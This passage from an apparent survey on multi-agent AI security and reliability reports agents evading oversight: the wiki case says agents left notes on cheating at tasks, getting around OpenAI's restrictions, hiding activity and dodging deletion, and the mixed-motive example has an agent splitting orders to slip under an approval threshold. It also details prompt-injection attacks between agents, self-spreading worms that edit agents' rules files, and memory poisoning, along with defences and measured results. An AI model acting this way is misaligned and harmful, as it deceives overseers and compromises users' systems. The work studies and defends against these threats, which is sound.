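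| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Protecting agents separately stopped nearly all of these attacks. The remaining 0.2% amounts to about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all involving boundary laundering. This suggests that the gap between agents was a small part of the danger in this benchmark. But the benchmark's attack goals come from tests of single agents, and an attacker who targeted the gap might succeed more often. The researchers also warn against reading GPT-5.5's zero result as general immunity, since a large public competition found successful attacks on every frontier model it tested.

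Most of the drop in task completion comes from CaMeL itself. On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks for an orchestrator and four sub-agents, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the drops were 13.4 points and a further 0.85.

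Most of these failures occurred because the agents had to commit to a plan before seeing any results. An ordinary orchestrator can respond to an unexpected error by calling another agent, but one using CaMeL can do so only if its plan already allowed for that error. The defence removes much of the flexibility that control-flow hijacking exploits, but legitimate tasks sometimes need that flexibility too.

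Multi-CaMeL also leaves some attacks possible. A page could still supply wrong dates, because the defence protects the plan and doesn't check whether the data is true. The current software can miss some indirect ways untrusted text influences a variable. The method doesn't yet cover agents that communicate as equals or through shared memory.

### Limiting borrowed authority

Multi-CaMeL controls what agents may put in their instructions to one another. Developers can also add controls at the end of the chain, when an agent is about to use a powerful tool. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request, so a message to another agent can count even if the sender never uses a sensitive tool.

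In one example, a user installs an outside developer's web-search agent in a system that also has a smart-lock agent. The search agent can't unlock the door, but its hidden instructions tell it to ask the smart-lock agent to do so. The smart-lock agent complies because it has the authority to unlock the door and the request comes from another agent in the system. A hostile web page can also hijack a trusted search agent and make it send the same request.

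The researchers' defence, SEAgent, uses mandatory access control, meaning that the system enforces rules that the agents themselves can't waive. Developers first label each agent and tool. An agent from an unverified source has the label "unfiltered", for instance, and a tool's label includes whether the tool reads, writes or executes and how sensitive its action is. As the agents work, SEAgent draws a graph of the information passing between them. Before each tool call, it checks the path that led there:

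unverified search agent → smart-lock agent → unlock tool

One SEAgent rule forbids any path from an unverified agent to a tool with more than low sensitivity, however many agents lie between them. SEAgent therefore blocks the call, even though the smart-lock agent is normally allowed to unlock the door. A similar rule applies to paths that start at a tool returning unverified outside content, which covers the case where a trusted agent has read a hostile page. When no rule matches, SEAgent allows the action.

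In the calendar task, that second rule could block the legitimate request as well as the attack, because the dates come from an outside page and entering them changes the employee's calendar. A developer could avoid this by giving the clerk separate tools for adding an entry and for sharing the calendar, and labelling only the sharing tool as sensitive. The protection then depends on how finely the developer divides the tools and how well they label them.

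SEAgent reduced the attack success rate on the original AgentDojo benchmark from 39.14% to zero, but AgentDojo tests single agents. Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for attacks between agents and relied on the smart-lock case.

The evidence on usefulness is also uneven. In single-agent tests without SEAgent's memory component, correctness stayed close to that of an unprotected agent. SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks that involved looking something up on Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. With the memory component, average correctness fell from 72.97% to 68.29%. The researchers switched off the access rules for the multi-agent tests, so it is still unknown how many legitimate multi-agent tasks the rules would block. Without those rules, SEAgent raised success slightly on travel tasks, from 71.97% to 74.24%, and more on mortgage tasks, from 52.46% to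 63.11%.

Other defences also follow the path between agents. *SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares the paths that a system's design allows with those its agents take during a run, which makes an unexpected connection easy to spot. But a hijacked run may use only permitted connections, so the monitor, a language model, also examines the messages. The paper demonstrates this approach in two case studies.

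*SafeFlow* (2026) likewise traces outside content through messages and tool calls to a sensitive action. The three other defences in its comparison use only the prompt and the pending action, so they can't tell where a request came from. SafeFlow also uses a language model to interpret parts of the run, so its decisions can vary.

All of these methods are harder to apply when agents reword what they pass on. Yang and colleagues list two open problems: how to keep a request's purpose and limits attached to it as agents transform it, and how to withdraw authority that has already spread to other agents.

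### What the single-agent diagram leaves out

The single-agent diagram of the calendar task is enough to reveal ordinary prompt injection. But it doesn't show the messages between the reader, the orchestrator and the clerk, because all three are in one box.

Control-flow hijacking depends on two arrows in that box. The first carries the reader's report to the orchestrator. It needs a note that the report contains findings and status information, either of which may have come from the page. The second carries the orchestrator's instruction to the clerk, and through it outside text can become a command to an agent with a login.

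The diagram also needs a trust boundary across the second arrow, between the orchestrator and the clerk, to mark where the developers have to check whether an instruction still reflects the employee's request. A single boundary around everything that works for the employee is no longer accurate once the work is divided, because the reader handles text from strangers and has no login, while the clerk can change the calendar.

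## How instructions and data spread between agents

Control-flow hijacking works on agents that are already cooperating on a task. Text from a malicious page can also remain after the task ends and reach agents that had no part in it. The text can spread through direct messages, stored memory, or other shared state such as a login or a shopping cart. Private data can spread the same way, often without an attacker.

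### Direct messages

As in the calendar example, a malicious page can affect agents that never open it. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (Deng, Gui and Zhang, 2026) lists three ways the page's text can reach these agents: in another agent's summary, in extracted data or in a delegated task.

Checking the sender's identity helps only a little. An agent that receives a message through A2A may know which agent sent it but not who wrote the text. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026) reports the same problem for agents linked through MCP, where a malicious request can be passed on in a trusted assistant's name.

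The sending agent can also be hostile. In *Web Fraud Attacks Against LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Kong, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker control of one travel assistant, the lowest-ranking agent in its group. This agent recommended a link to a malicious site, and the attack succeeded if an auditor agent accepted the link after rating its risk. The researchers tried each of 11 disguises for the link ten times. The disguises included misspelled brand names, a letter from another alphabet, and the words "this is an official link" inside the address.

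With GPT-4o mini and no defence, the attack succeeded in 50.9% of attempts. Adding one letter to a famous name worked nine times out of ten, but putting a famous address in front of the attacker's own never worked. The researchers tried three defences from earlier work, none of them designed for deceptive links. One lowered the average success rate to 47.2%, or four fewer successes in 110 attempts, which could easily be chance. The other two raised it to 82.7% and 83.6%.

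Adding agents to check the link gave mixed results. In tests on MetaGPT, averaged over runs with and without the defences, the attack succeeded 83.0% of the time against the auditor alone and 93.6% when a travel expert reviewed the link first. A vote among three experts lowered the rate to 78.2%, and a debate with an agent that proposed a safe link lowered it to 59.1%. The choice of model made a larger difference. In the version with a reviewer, Qwen-Plus accepted only 27.3% of the malicious links. All these models are old now. The paper also doesn't report how often the auditors rejected genuine links, so an auditor that rejected every link would have scored well.

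Ordinary software can do part of the auditor's job more reliably. It can extract the registered domain from a URL, ignore the rest of the URL, and compare the domain with a list of approved sites. Such a list is hard to write for an agent that searches for new hotels, but more practical for deciding where an agent may enter a password.

Developers can also use typed messages, which restrict what an agent can send. If the reader agent in the calendar task can return only a list of dates, it cannot pass on a sentence about sharing the calendar. Multi-CaMeL, which stopped every attack in its tests, uses a looser version of this approach. Free-text fields weaken the restriction. Even a field for the holiday's name could hold an instruction unless the software limits the field's length and contents or keeps the field from the planning model.

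### Instructions that copy themselves

A planted instruction can include a command to repeat it to other agents, which lets it spread without further work from the attacker. Deng and colleagues describe two 2024 papers that established this danger. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* showed that injected instructions can spread between language model agents through their messages. *Agent Smith* showed that a single image could jailbreak large numbers of agents that process images, causing them to stop following their safety rules.

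A simple model from epidemiology gives a first idea of whether such an instruction will spread:

expected new infections = contacts × chance of uptake

Suppose each infected agent contacts four others, and each of those has a 0.3 chance of taking up the instruction. Each infected agent then causes 1.2 new infections on average, so 100 infected agents lead to 120, then 144, and the outbreak grows. If the chance is 0.2, the average is 0.8, so 100 infected agents lead to 80, then 64, and the outbreak dies out. With four contacts, the average is exactly one when the chance is 0.25. Developers can bring the average below one by making agents less likely to take up the instruction or by letting each agent contact fewer others.

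The number of contacts has to include every contact an agent makes while it is infected. If it contacts four agents every day and nobody cleans it for a week, an uptake of 0.2 gives 5.6 new infections, not the 0.8 expected from one day's contacts. An instruction that an agent saves to a file is therefore much more dangerous than one that disappears when the session ends.

The model also assumes that all agents are alike. Real agents may share a group chat, where many of the copies reach agents that already have the instruction. One agent may post to a channel with thousands of readers while most message nobody. Agents that run on the same language model will tend to follow the same text, so uptake could be near 1 in one company and near 0 in another. An outbreak that should grow on average can still die out if the first few agents it reaches don't follow the instruction.

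*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents accepted an attack's instructions on OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw loads a file of operating rules at the start of every session. The attack persuades an agent to add to this file a command to run at startup and a rule to send the same instructions to other agents in its shared channels, so each agent that accepts them then tries to persuade others.

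The researchers ran 2,250 trials on a closed network with five models. In 63% of the trials, the agent saved the instructions, ran the command and passed the instructions on. The rate was 84% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. Allowing up to three attempts helped the attacker, since the attack succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 only 22% of the time on the first attempt. The most effective route was a malicious add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace, which succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 55% for a direct message and 51% for a link to a web page.

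Assuming five contacts per round, Zhang and colleagues estimate 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections for MiniMax-M2.5 and 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 for Kimi-K2.5. Both are well above 1, but the test network had no human conversation to dilute the hostile messages, and the researchers expect slower spread in practice. They also modelled cleanup by owners. Cleaning 5% of infected agents each round leaves at least 95% of all agents infected in the long run, and cleaning half leaves 37% to 58%, depending on the AI model.

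The tests of defences, on four of the five models, reveal a problem with using the overall success rate in this calculation:

| Protection | Saved the instructions | Ran the command | Passed them on | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Limits on commands | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Limiting which commands an agent may run brings the overall rate to zero, but the protection is incomplete because 70% of agents still passed the instructions on. Five contacts would therefore produce about 3.5 new carriers, and the attacker would only need a payload that doesn't use a forbidden command.

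The sandbox ran the agent's tools in a temporary container and discarded any changes to its files, so the instructions never reached the next session. But it also discards useful changes. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files the researchers found on GitHub had the sandbox switched on.

Written warnings in the agent's own rules worked less well. General advice to be careful lowered the attack's success rate from 65% to 55%, and an explicit ban on changing the rules at a stranger's request lowered it to 37%. The ban failed mostly because the model read it in the same file as the hostile steps and followed the steps, which were more specific.

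Instructions spread somewhat less far when agents reword them. In chains of up to five agents, instructions that each agent had to write out again travelled 3.0 steps on average, while the marketplace add-on, which stays identical, travelled 4.8. The attack also works outside OpenClaw. The scanner in another framework, Hermes Agent, blocked the original add-ons, but adapted versions passed it every time and succeeded in 57% of trials.

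OpenAI found the same behaviour in its own tests. On September 25, it disclosed that simulated agents had copied hostile instructions into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI observed no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against such copying.

### Stored memory

An instruction saved in memory can reach an agent that starts work long after the hostile page has gone. One agent reads the page and saves the instruction in a summary, a note or a task list. Later, another agent finds the saved text in a search, or its software loads the text automatically.

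Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, reduce this to a sequence of three events:

tainted write → exposed read → high-risk action

A write is tainted if its content comes from an untrusted source or from a model that has read one. A read is exposed if the content reaches the model. A program that only checks a file's format doesn't expose the model to the file's content. High-risk actions include sending messages, running programs and writing to files that other agents load. Zha and Wang argue that the read is the dangerous step, because untrusted text can then start to influence what the agent does.

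The paper demonstrated the attack on three open-source frameworks, which it left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. The best targets were files of scheduled tasks, which an agent checks regularly without being asked. The hostile text spread through chains of three agents, including a chain across different frameworks, without any human action after the first message. The paper gives no trial counts for these results, so they show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work.

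*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, cites earlier evidence that poisoned content spreads more readily through shared memory than through separate memories. It also describes "memory contagion", in which biased judgements in saved records affect the agents that later use those records, even without an attacker.

Developers can label what goes into memory. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a design for shared memory, each entry has this form:

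entry = (identifier, content, owner, visibility, sources, trust label, other metadata)

An ordinary memory search ranks entries by how well their content fits the question, so it doesn't show whether an entry came from a private or untrusted source. Each entry's list of sources provides this information and lets developers trace the effects of a hostile page. If one agent summarises the page and another writes a note based on the summary, the developers can use the lists to find and withdraw both once they learn about the page.

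Zha and Wang built their defence on similar labels. The software does not show a tainted file to a model that can still take high-risk actions, and a model that has read untrusted text from outside can no longer take those actions. The software also locks the agent's main configuration files and accepts new memories only in a fixed format, which keeps free-form summaries out of trusted memory. In one framework, these rules together blocked every attack chain that Zha and Wang had demonstrated, and they report that ordinary tasks still worked. They also prove that no instruction can complete the three-event sequence, as long as the software checks every exposed read and labels everything an exposed model writes.

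Sending messages and using network tools both count as high-risk, so a strict version of the rules would block the calendar task, much as the Trail of Bits rule would. To allow the task, a check outside the model would first have to clear the holiday page's text. The proof assumes such a check exists, but the defence's usefulness depends on how good it is.

Giving memories an expiry date is simpler. It would help because hostile text doesn't disappear by itself. In all 90 tests by Zhang and colleagues, it was still in the agent's file after five restarts. Neither they nor Zha and Wang tested expiry, though, and it has two weaknesses. An agent that checks its task list every few minutes will read a hostile entry long before a one-week limit removes it. And if an agent rewrites an old note, the copy may get a new date unless the software keeps the original one.

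### Shared browser and workflow state

Agents can affect one another through a shared account, even if they exchange no messages and have no common memory store. Suppose a user has one agent for groceries and another for birthday presents, and both use the same account at an online shop. A hostile page persuades the grocery agent to change the delivery address and add a gift card to the cart. The next day, the other agent adds a book and checks out, paying for the gift card and sending everything to the wrong address, although it received no instruction from the attacker. Filtering messages between the agents wouldn't prevent this, because the attack doesn't use any.

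Agents in the same browser can also share logins. One of the Trail of Bits attacks made an agent open a link that signed the user in to the attacker's account. A second agent in the same browser might then upload the user's documents to that account. Agents that share tabs can also interfere with each other by accident, for instance if one loads a new page just as the other is about to click a button.

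A separate browser profile for each agent would keep their cookies and tabs apart, which deals with the login and the misdirected click. The agents would still share a cart if the shop stores it with the account. The closest measurement is the sandbox result for OpenClaw, but that sandbox protected the agent's files, not the user's accounts on websites. A better place to stop the cart attack is just before payment, when the agent, or preferably ordinary software, can reread the cart and compare its contents and the address with the user's request. If the shop or the user's software also records which agent made each change, someone can work out afterwards how the gift card got into the cart.

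Public web pages are shared state as well. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters investigation, describes a case involving OpenAI agents. Two researchers searching the internet for unauthorised agent activity found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a small German-language wiki for programmers. The activity began in May 2026. The agents had left notes on how to cheat at their tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Server logs traced much of the traffic to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI uses.

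In June, the site's administrators began deleting the pages in alphabetical order. One agent wrote that the deletions seemed to be alphabetical and pointed readers to a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The number of edits isn't enough to tell how many other agents followed the advice. But the agents had a channel that a diagram of OpenAI's own system would not include, because it ran through a third-party website.

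*When Agents Talk* (2026), by 10a Labs, examined 228,684 posts on Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents, from 17 days in January and February. A language model classified 18.28% as toxic, manipulative or malicious, though the researchers warn it probably labelled too many posts manipulative. The explicitly malicious posts, which a security expert also reviewed, made up 1.48%. They included attempts to steal credentials and to get agents to run commands or install untrusted add-ons.

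At that rate, an agent that read 100 posts at random would have about a 77% chance of reading at least one malicious post. This measures only exposure, because the study didn't test how many agents obeyed. People can also post through agent accounts, so humans wrote some of the posts, but that makes little difference to an agent reading them.

### Private data that reaches the wrong agent

Each of these channels can also carry private data to an agent that shouldn't have it. Researchers often define such leaks as violations of contextual integrity, the idea that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which someone shared it. For example, an employee's agent may tell the personnel department about a medical appointment, but a colleague's agent needs to know only that the employee is busy from 10 to 11.

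*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) ran 1,000 scenarios on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, once with a single agent and once with a coordinator and a worker. Dividing the work lowered the share of runs that leaked private data in the final answer from 43.2% to 27.2%. But in 68.8% of runs, the messages between the two agents contained data that the task didn't require, and so did shared memory in 46.7%.

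In 41.7% of all runs, private data leaked inside the system but did not appear in the final answer. Someone who checked only the final answers would have missed about 60% of the runs with a leak. Attackers made little difference, since the leak rate for messages was 69.3% without any attack. However, the definition of a leak is strict and includes any unnecessary sharing between two agents of the same system, even if no outsider sees the data.

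Filters on the final answer don't reduce these internal leaks. In a separate set of scenarios without attacks, one filter cut leaks in the answer from 48% to 1% but left the internal rate at 31%. Instructions to respect privacy cut leaks in the answer to 19%, but internal leaks only to 29%.

Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026), in *PiSAs*, tested newer models in workplaces where several people share a system of agents. They distinguish between using a fact for the wrong purpose and revealing it to the wrong person. In 265 scenarios, they compared one agent that could see everything with a group in which each person had an agent that saw only that person's data. The table gives results for three of the eight models, all with strong instructions to protect privacy:

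| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong purpose, one agent | 40.3% | 19.3% | 36.5% |
| Wrong purpose, separate agents | 11.4% | 11.9% | 19.7% |
| Wrong person, separate agents | 10.2% | 13.1% | 15.2% |
| Tasks correct, one agent | 83.3% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Tasks correct, separate agents | 71.1% | 41.9% | 57.8% |

The first three rows give the share of off-limits facts that leaked in at least one of three runs, so the rate for a single run would be lower. Separate agents leaked less, largely because they shared less information of every kind, and they got fewer tasks right for the same reason. The researchers designed every task so that the agents could complete it without a leak.

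With GPT-5.6 Sol and the strongest privacy instructions, giving the agents private and shared memory stores reduced wrong-purpose leaks in messages from 9.9% to 6.4%, because the agents looked things up instead of asking. But leaks to the wrong person rose from 14.9–28.0% to 35.6–50.0%, depending on the instructions, because agents wrote private facts into the shared store, which everyone could read.

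To prevent this, developers need to know at which step the data leaks. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) describes a test that plants private facts in ordinary-looking files. The test separately records whether the agent opens a file, whether a fact reaches the software that writes memories, and whether the fact ends up in the user's own memory store or someone else's. The same kind of fact can be private for one user and not for another, so a fixed list of sensitive topics wouldn't be enough.

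Agents can leak more information in longer conversations. In *Loose Lips*, Sharma, Hussain and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents with separate memories talk in roles such as patient and psychiatrist, using open Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models. Leaks rose by up to three times when conversations went from one turn to six. The rates were low, but models that shared more of what the task required also leaked more. The best at the task, a small Qwen3 model, shared 45.6% of the necessary facts and 4.7% of the inappropriate ones, compared with 24.5% and 0.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

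Filtering what the model passes on can reduce leaks, but the agent may also gather fewer of the facts it needs. In the single-agent version of Gupta and colleagues' test, a filter called PrivacyChecker reduced wrong-purpose leaks from 24.8% to about 6%, while the share of necessary facts the agent gathered fell from 97.0% to 77.9%.

The same model leaked 0.2% of facts unrelated to the task, but 35.7% of the private details attached to something useful, such as the reason for an absence. A typed message with fields only for the start and end of the absence would leave no room for the reason. Gupta and colleagues found that supplying facts in such a cleaned-up form, with a note on what was private, substantially reduced leaks. But someone had to decide in advance what each task needed, which is harder when an agent works out its steps as it goes.

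## How agents fail together without an attacker

Even without an attacker, agents often leak private data to one another. They can also get a whole task wrong when one agent makes an ordinary mistake and the others pass it on, build on it or fail to notice it.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task involves ten hand-offs between agents, and each hand-off is right 98% of the time. If the errors are independent and any one of them ruins the task, the chance of success is:

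0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82

Nearly one task in five fails, although each agent looks reliable on its own. Now suppose a checker finds and corrects half of the errors at each hand-off. Each hand-off is then right 99% of the time:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90

But a checker that runs on the same model may misread the same page in the same way, and then it will approve the error. If it shares half of the agent's mistakes and catches half of the rest, it catches only a quarter of them:

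0.985¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

The checker now gives about half the benefit. Real tasks are less tidy, because some errors don't matter and agents sometimes recover from others.

Using a different model for the checker helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong answers. In a larger set, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer keys could explain part of this pattern, since accurate models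 would agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

The researchers also used models to grade other models. The graders scored weaker models too high, because a grader marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

Voting has the same weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer for 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select it.

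It's therefore safer to check an agent's work against something other than another model's opinion. In the calendar task, ordinary software could compare the dates with a second official list of holidays.

### Six ways a team can fail

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a Gradient Institute report, describes six failure modes in groups of agents that a single organisation controls. Its examples are invented, so they show how a failure could happen but not how often it does.

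The first example is a cascading failure. A forecasting agent at a manufacturer misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K units". The procurement agent orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory's schedule, and the logistics agent reserves trucks and warehouses. None of them checks the number. A simple rule in the ordering software could catch this error by requiring a person to approve any order several times larger than usual.

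Agents can also misunderstand a correct message. For example, during a power cut, an agent managing the electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning it is no longer about to fail. The agent that writes public announcements takes this to mean the substation is fixed and tells residents to use power normally. The sudden demand causes a second blackout. A typed message with separate fields for "out of danger" and "ready for full load" could prevent this.

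Agreement between agents can be misleading too. Suppose three agents check the price of a hotel room, and the page says in small print that the £40 price is per person. If all three run on the same model, they may all miss this and report £40 for the room. Reid and colleagues call this monoculture collapse. Or one agent may read the small print correctly but abandon its answer after seeing the other two agents' answers, which is called conformity bias. Using different models may help with monoculture collapse, but conformity bias can occur whatever models the agents use.

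*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of conformity in 3,211 failed runs on tasks that included medical questions, coding and finance. In most failures, the agents had trouble correcting an error or reaching a decision, rather than just making a mistake in the first round. Many failures appeared only after the agents had seen one another's answers. The sample contains no successful runs, so it can't show how often discussion helps. But it suggests that developers should record each agent's answer before the discussion and keep correct minority answers from being lost.

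*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes two forecasting cases that show how agents can fail together without an attacker. In one, criticism from other agents removed a minority view. In the other, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

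An agent can also fail because it doesn't consider what another agent knows or will do, which Reid and colleagues call deficient theory of mind. In their example, a retailer's sales agent predicts a 300% rise in demand for retro games consoles. The inventory and pricing agents each respond sensibly to the forecast, but without considering the other's response. The inventory agent orders a huge number of consoles, assuming that the price will stay the same, while the pricing agent raises the price by 250%. Customers stop buying just as the consoles arrive.

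The last failure mode is mixed motives, which can arise even when all the agents belong to one company. For example, one agent tries to keep products in stock, while another tries to limit the money tied up in unsold goods. The second agent delays orders, so the first marks them all as critical. The second then requires the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, so the first splits large orders into purchases of $9,999. The company loses its bulk discounts and gets an unpredictable mix of shortages and surpluses.

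### Two agents editing one booking

Agents can also fail because of the order in which they happen to act, which programmers call a race. Suppose one agent extends a hotel booking to three nights while another adds breakfast. The hotel's website saves the whole form each time:

| Time | Action | Booking on the website |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Both agents open the booking | Two nights, no breakfast |
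| 10:03 | The first agent changes it to three nights | Three nights, no breakfast |
| 10:04 | The second agent adds breakfast and saves its old copy of the form | Two nights, breakfast |

The extra night has disappeared, but neither agent received an error, and both report success. This is a lost update. *S-Bus* (2026), which describes software for managing agents' shared data, defines this generally as two agents reading the same version and both saving changes based on it, with the second saving without rereading the data after the first save.

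Databases have had to deal with races for decades. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that language models make the problem worse because they are slow. A tool may finish in milliseconds, but a model can take seconds or minutes to choose an action, and other agents may change the data several times in the meantime. The old value also stays in the model's context, and *CoAgent* (2026) points out that the agent will keep using it until the surrounding software makes it reread the data or sends it the change.

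Corrections can also arrive too late. One agent might send out a travel plan and another might correct the date, but a third may already be buying tickets for the old date.

Developers have run into such problems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a user's report that one toolkit failed to combine the updates of agents running in parallel, so the final result was missing some of their work.

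A website can prevent lost updates by numbering each version of a booking. When an agent saves a change, it also sends the number of the version it read, and the website rejects the change if that number is out of date. The agent then has to start again from the current version. Alternatively, the website could lock the booking while one agent works on it, but every other agent would have to wait while that agent's model chooses its next action.

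Version numbers don't help when a change to one record depends on another. If one agent moves a flight to Saturday while another books a hotel for Friday, each saves its change to an up-to-date booking, but the dates no longer match. STORM, a system for coding agents from *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026), deals with this by accepting an edit only if the edited file and the other files the edit depends on haven't changed since the agent last saw them.

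Tests on coding tasks suggest that such controls can determine whether a team outperforms a single agent. Yang, Li and colleagues cite a test in which a single agent scored 57.2%, a team sharing one copy of the code scored 55.5%, and a team whose members each had a separate copy scored 63.3%. In the STORM paper's tests, a team with separate copies scored 72.7 and a single agent scored 68.7.

Giving each agent its own copy of a codebase and merging the results later doesn't always work for web agents, because they may act on things that can't be copied, such as the last room in a hotel. If the hotel's website has no version checks, developers could let only one agent change the booking and have the others send it their requests.

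Race conditions probably explain fewer multi-agent failures than Yang, Li and colleagues suggest. They cite a study that attributes 36.9% of such failures to misalignment between agents, and they trace that share to out-of-date or inconsistent data. But an agent can also misunderstand or ignore another agent when no data has changed.

### When several agents do better than one

The same paper cites failure rates of 41% to 86.7% for multi-agent systems on popular benchmarks. These rates don't show whether a single agent would have done better.

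Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and covered 260 combinations of model, benchmark and set-up. The single agent and the teams had the same tools, prompts and computing budget.

In the independent teams, agents worked separately, and a final step joined their answers without comparing them. In the centralised teams, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked it. Agents in the decentralised teams debated with one another, and the hybrid teams combined an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents. The table shows how the worst and best kinds of team changed the success rate relative to one agent:

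| Benchmark | Task | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | +57% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | −35% | +9.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | −11% | +5.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | −19.2% | +1.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | −14.9% | −2.1% |
| PlanCraft | Making items in Minecraft | −70.0% | −39.1% |

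In financial analysis, success rose from 34.9% of tasks to 63.1%. On the web-browsing benchmark, the best team raised success only from 31.8% to 34.7%. Across all benchmarks and teams, the average change was −0.3%.

Financial analysis suits a team because one agent can read regulatory news while another goes through company filings. In PlanCraft's crafting tasks, each step depends on the previous one. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item in three steps, while a team used much of its budget on messages about who should do what.

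Teams also tended to help less when one agent alone completed more than about 45% of the tasks. This finding held up best in the paper's statistical checks. Today's models are much stronger than those in the study, so a team would have less room to improve on the same tasks. However, users also give newer agents harder tasks.

The averages for each set-up show how much extra work the teams did:

| | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
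|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 46.6% | 37.0% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 45.2% |
| Extra turns | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Error amplification in the run | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The 17.2 is an estimate, based on the text the agents generated, of the extra work caused by coordination failures. It does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. A simpler measure divides a team's failure rate by a single agent's. Using the averages in the table, this ratio is 63.0 / 53.4 ≈ 1.18 for the independent teams and about 1 for the others. The paper gives a range of 1.1 to 1.3 for this measure.

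The larger figure is also hard to interpret because independent agents exchange no messages, and the paper's count of error types includes no coordination failures among them. The amplification figures had no significant link with success once the researchers accounted for other differences between the teams. The completion rates support the more modest conclusion that joining several agents' answers without comparing them is worse than using one agent.

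Checking did prevent some mistakes. Single agents left out information they needed in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% for centralised teams. In a separate web browsing test, strong sub-agents with a weak orchestrator did better than weak sub-agents with a strong orchestrator. Naik and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their data-leak tests, where a careful model gave more protection when used for the sub-agents than when used as the orchestrator.

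Adding agents quickly becomes expensive. Kim, Gu and colleagues fitted this formula for the number of turns taken by *n* agents:

turns = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724

Going from two agents to four nearly triples the number of turns. The researchers expect each agent's reasoning to suffer beyond three or four agents if the budget is fixed. But *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that, in teams that build web applications, each agent processed the least text when there were about eight agents, although the total kept rising. Text per agent doesn't measure the quality of the applications, so eight isn't necessarily the best size.

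### Agents that work for different people

Agents with different principals may have different goals. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) divides their failures into three kinds. Miscoordination occurs when agents fail to reach a goal they all share. Conflict occurs when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually because it harms someone outside the group.

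Two friends might tell their agents to arrange dinner together. If each agent assumes the other will book the table, neither books it. A single message between the agents could have prevented this miscoordination.

In one of the report's experiments, which involved no attacker, researchers trained one GPT-3.5 model to move right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and another to move left, following Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Because the researchers built in the disagreement, the 77.5% failure rate shows how often incompatible habits can cause failure, not how common such habits are.

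Conflict can arise even when every assistant follows its instructions. For example, an assistant might reserve a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. If many assistants do this, restaurants appear full and then lose customers to late cancellations. The restaurants could respond by charging a deposit, which would also affect people who book only one table.

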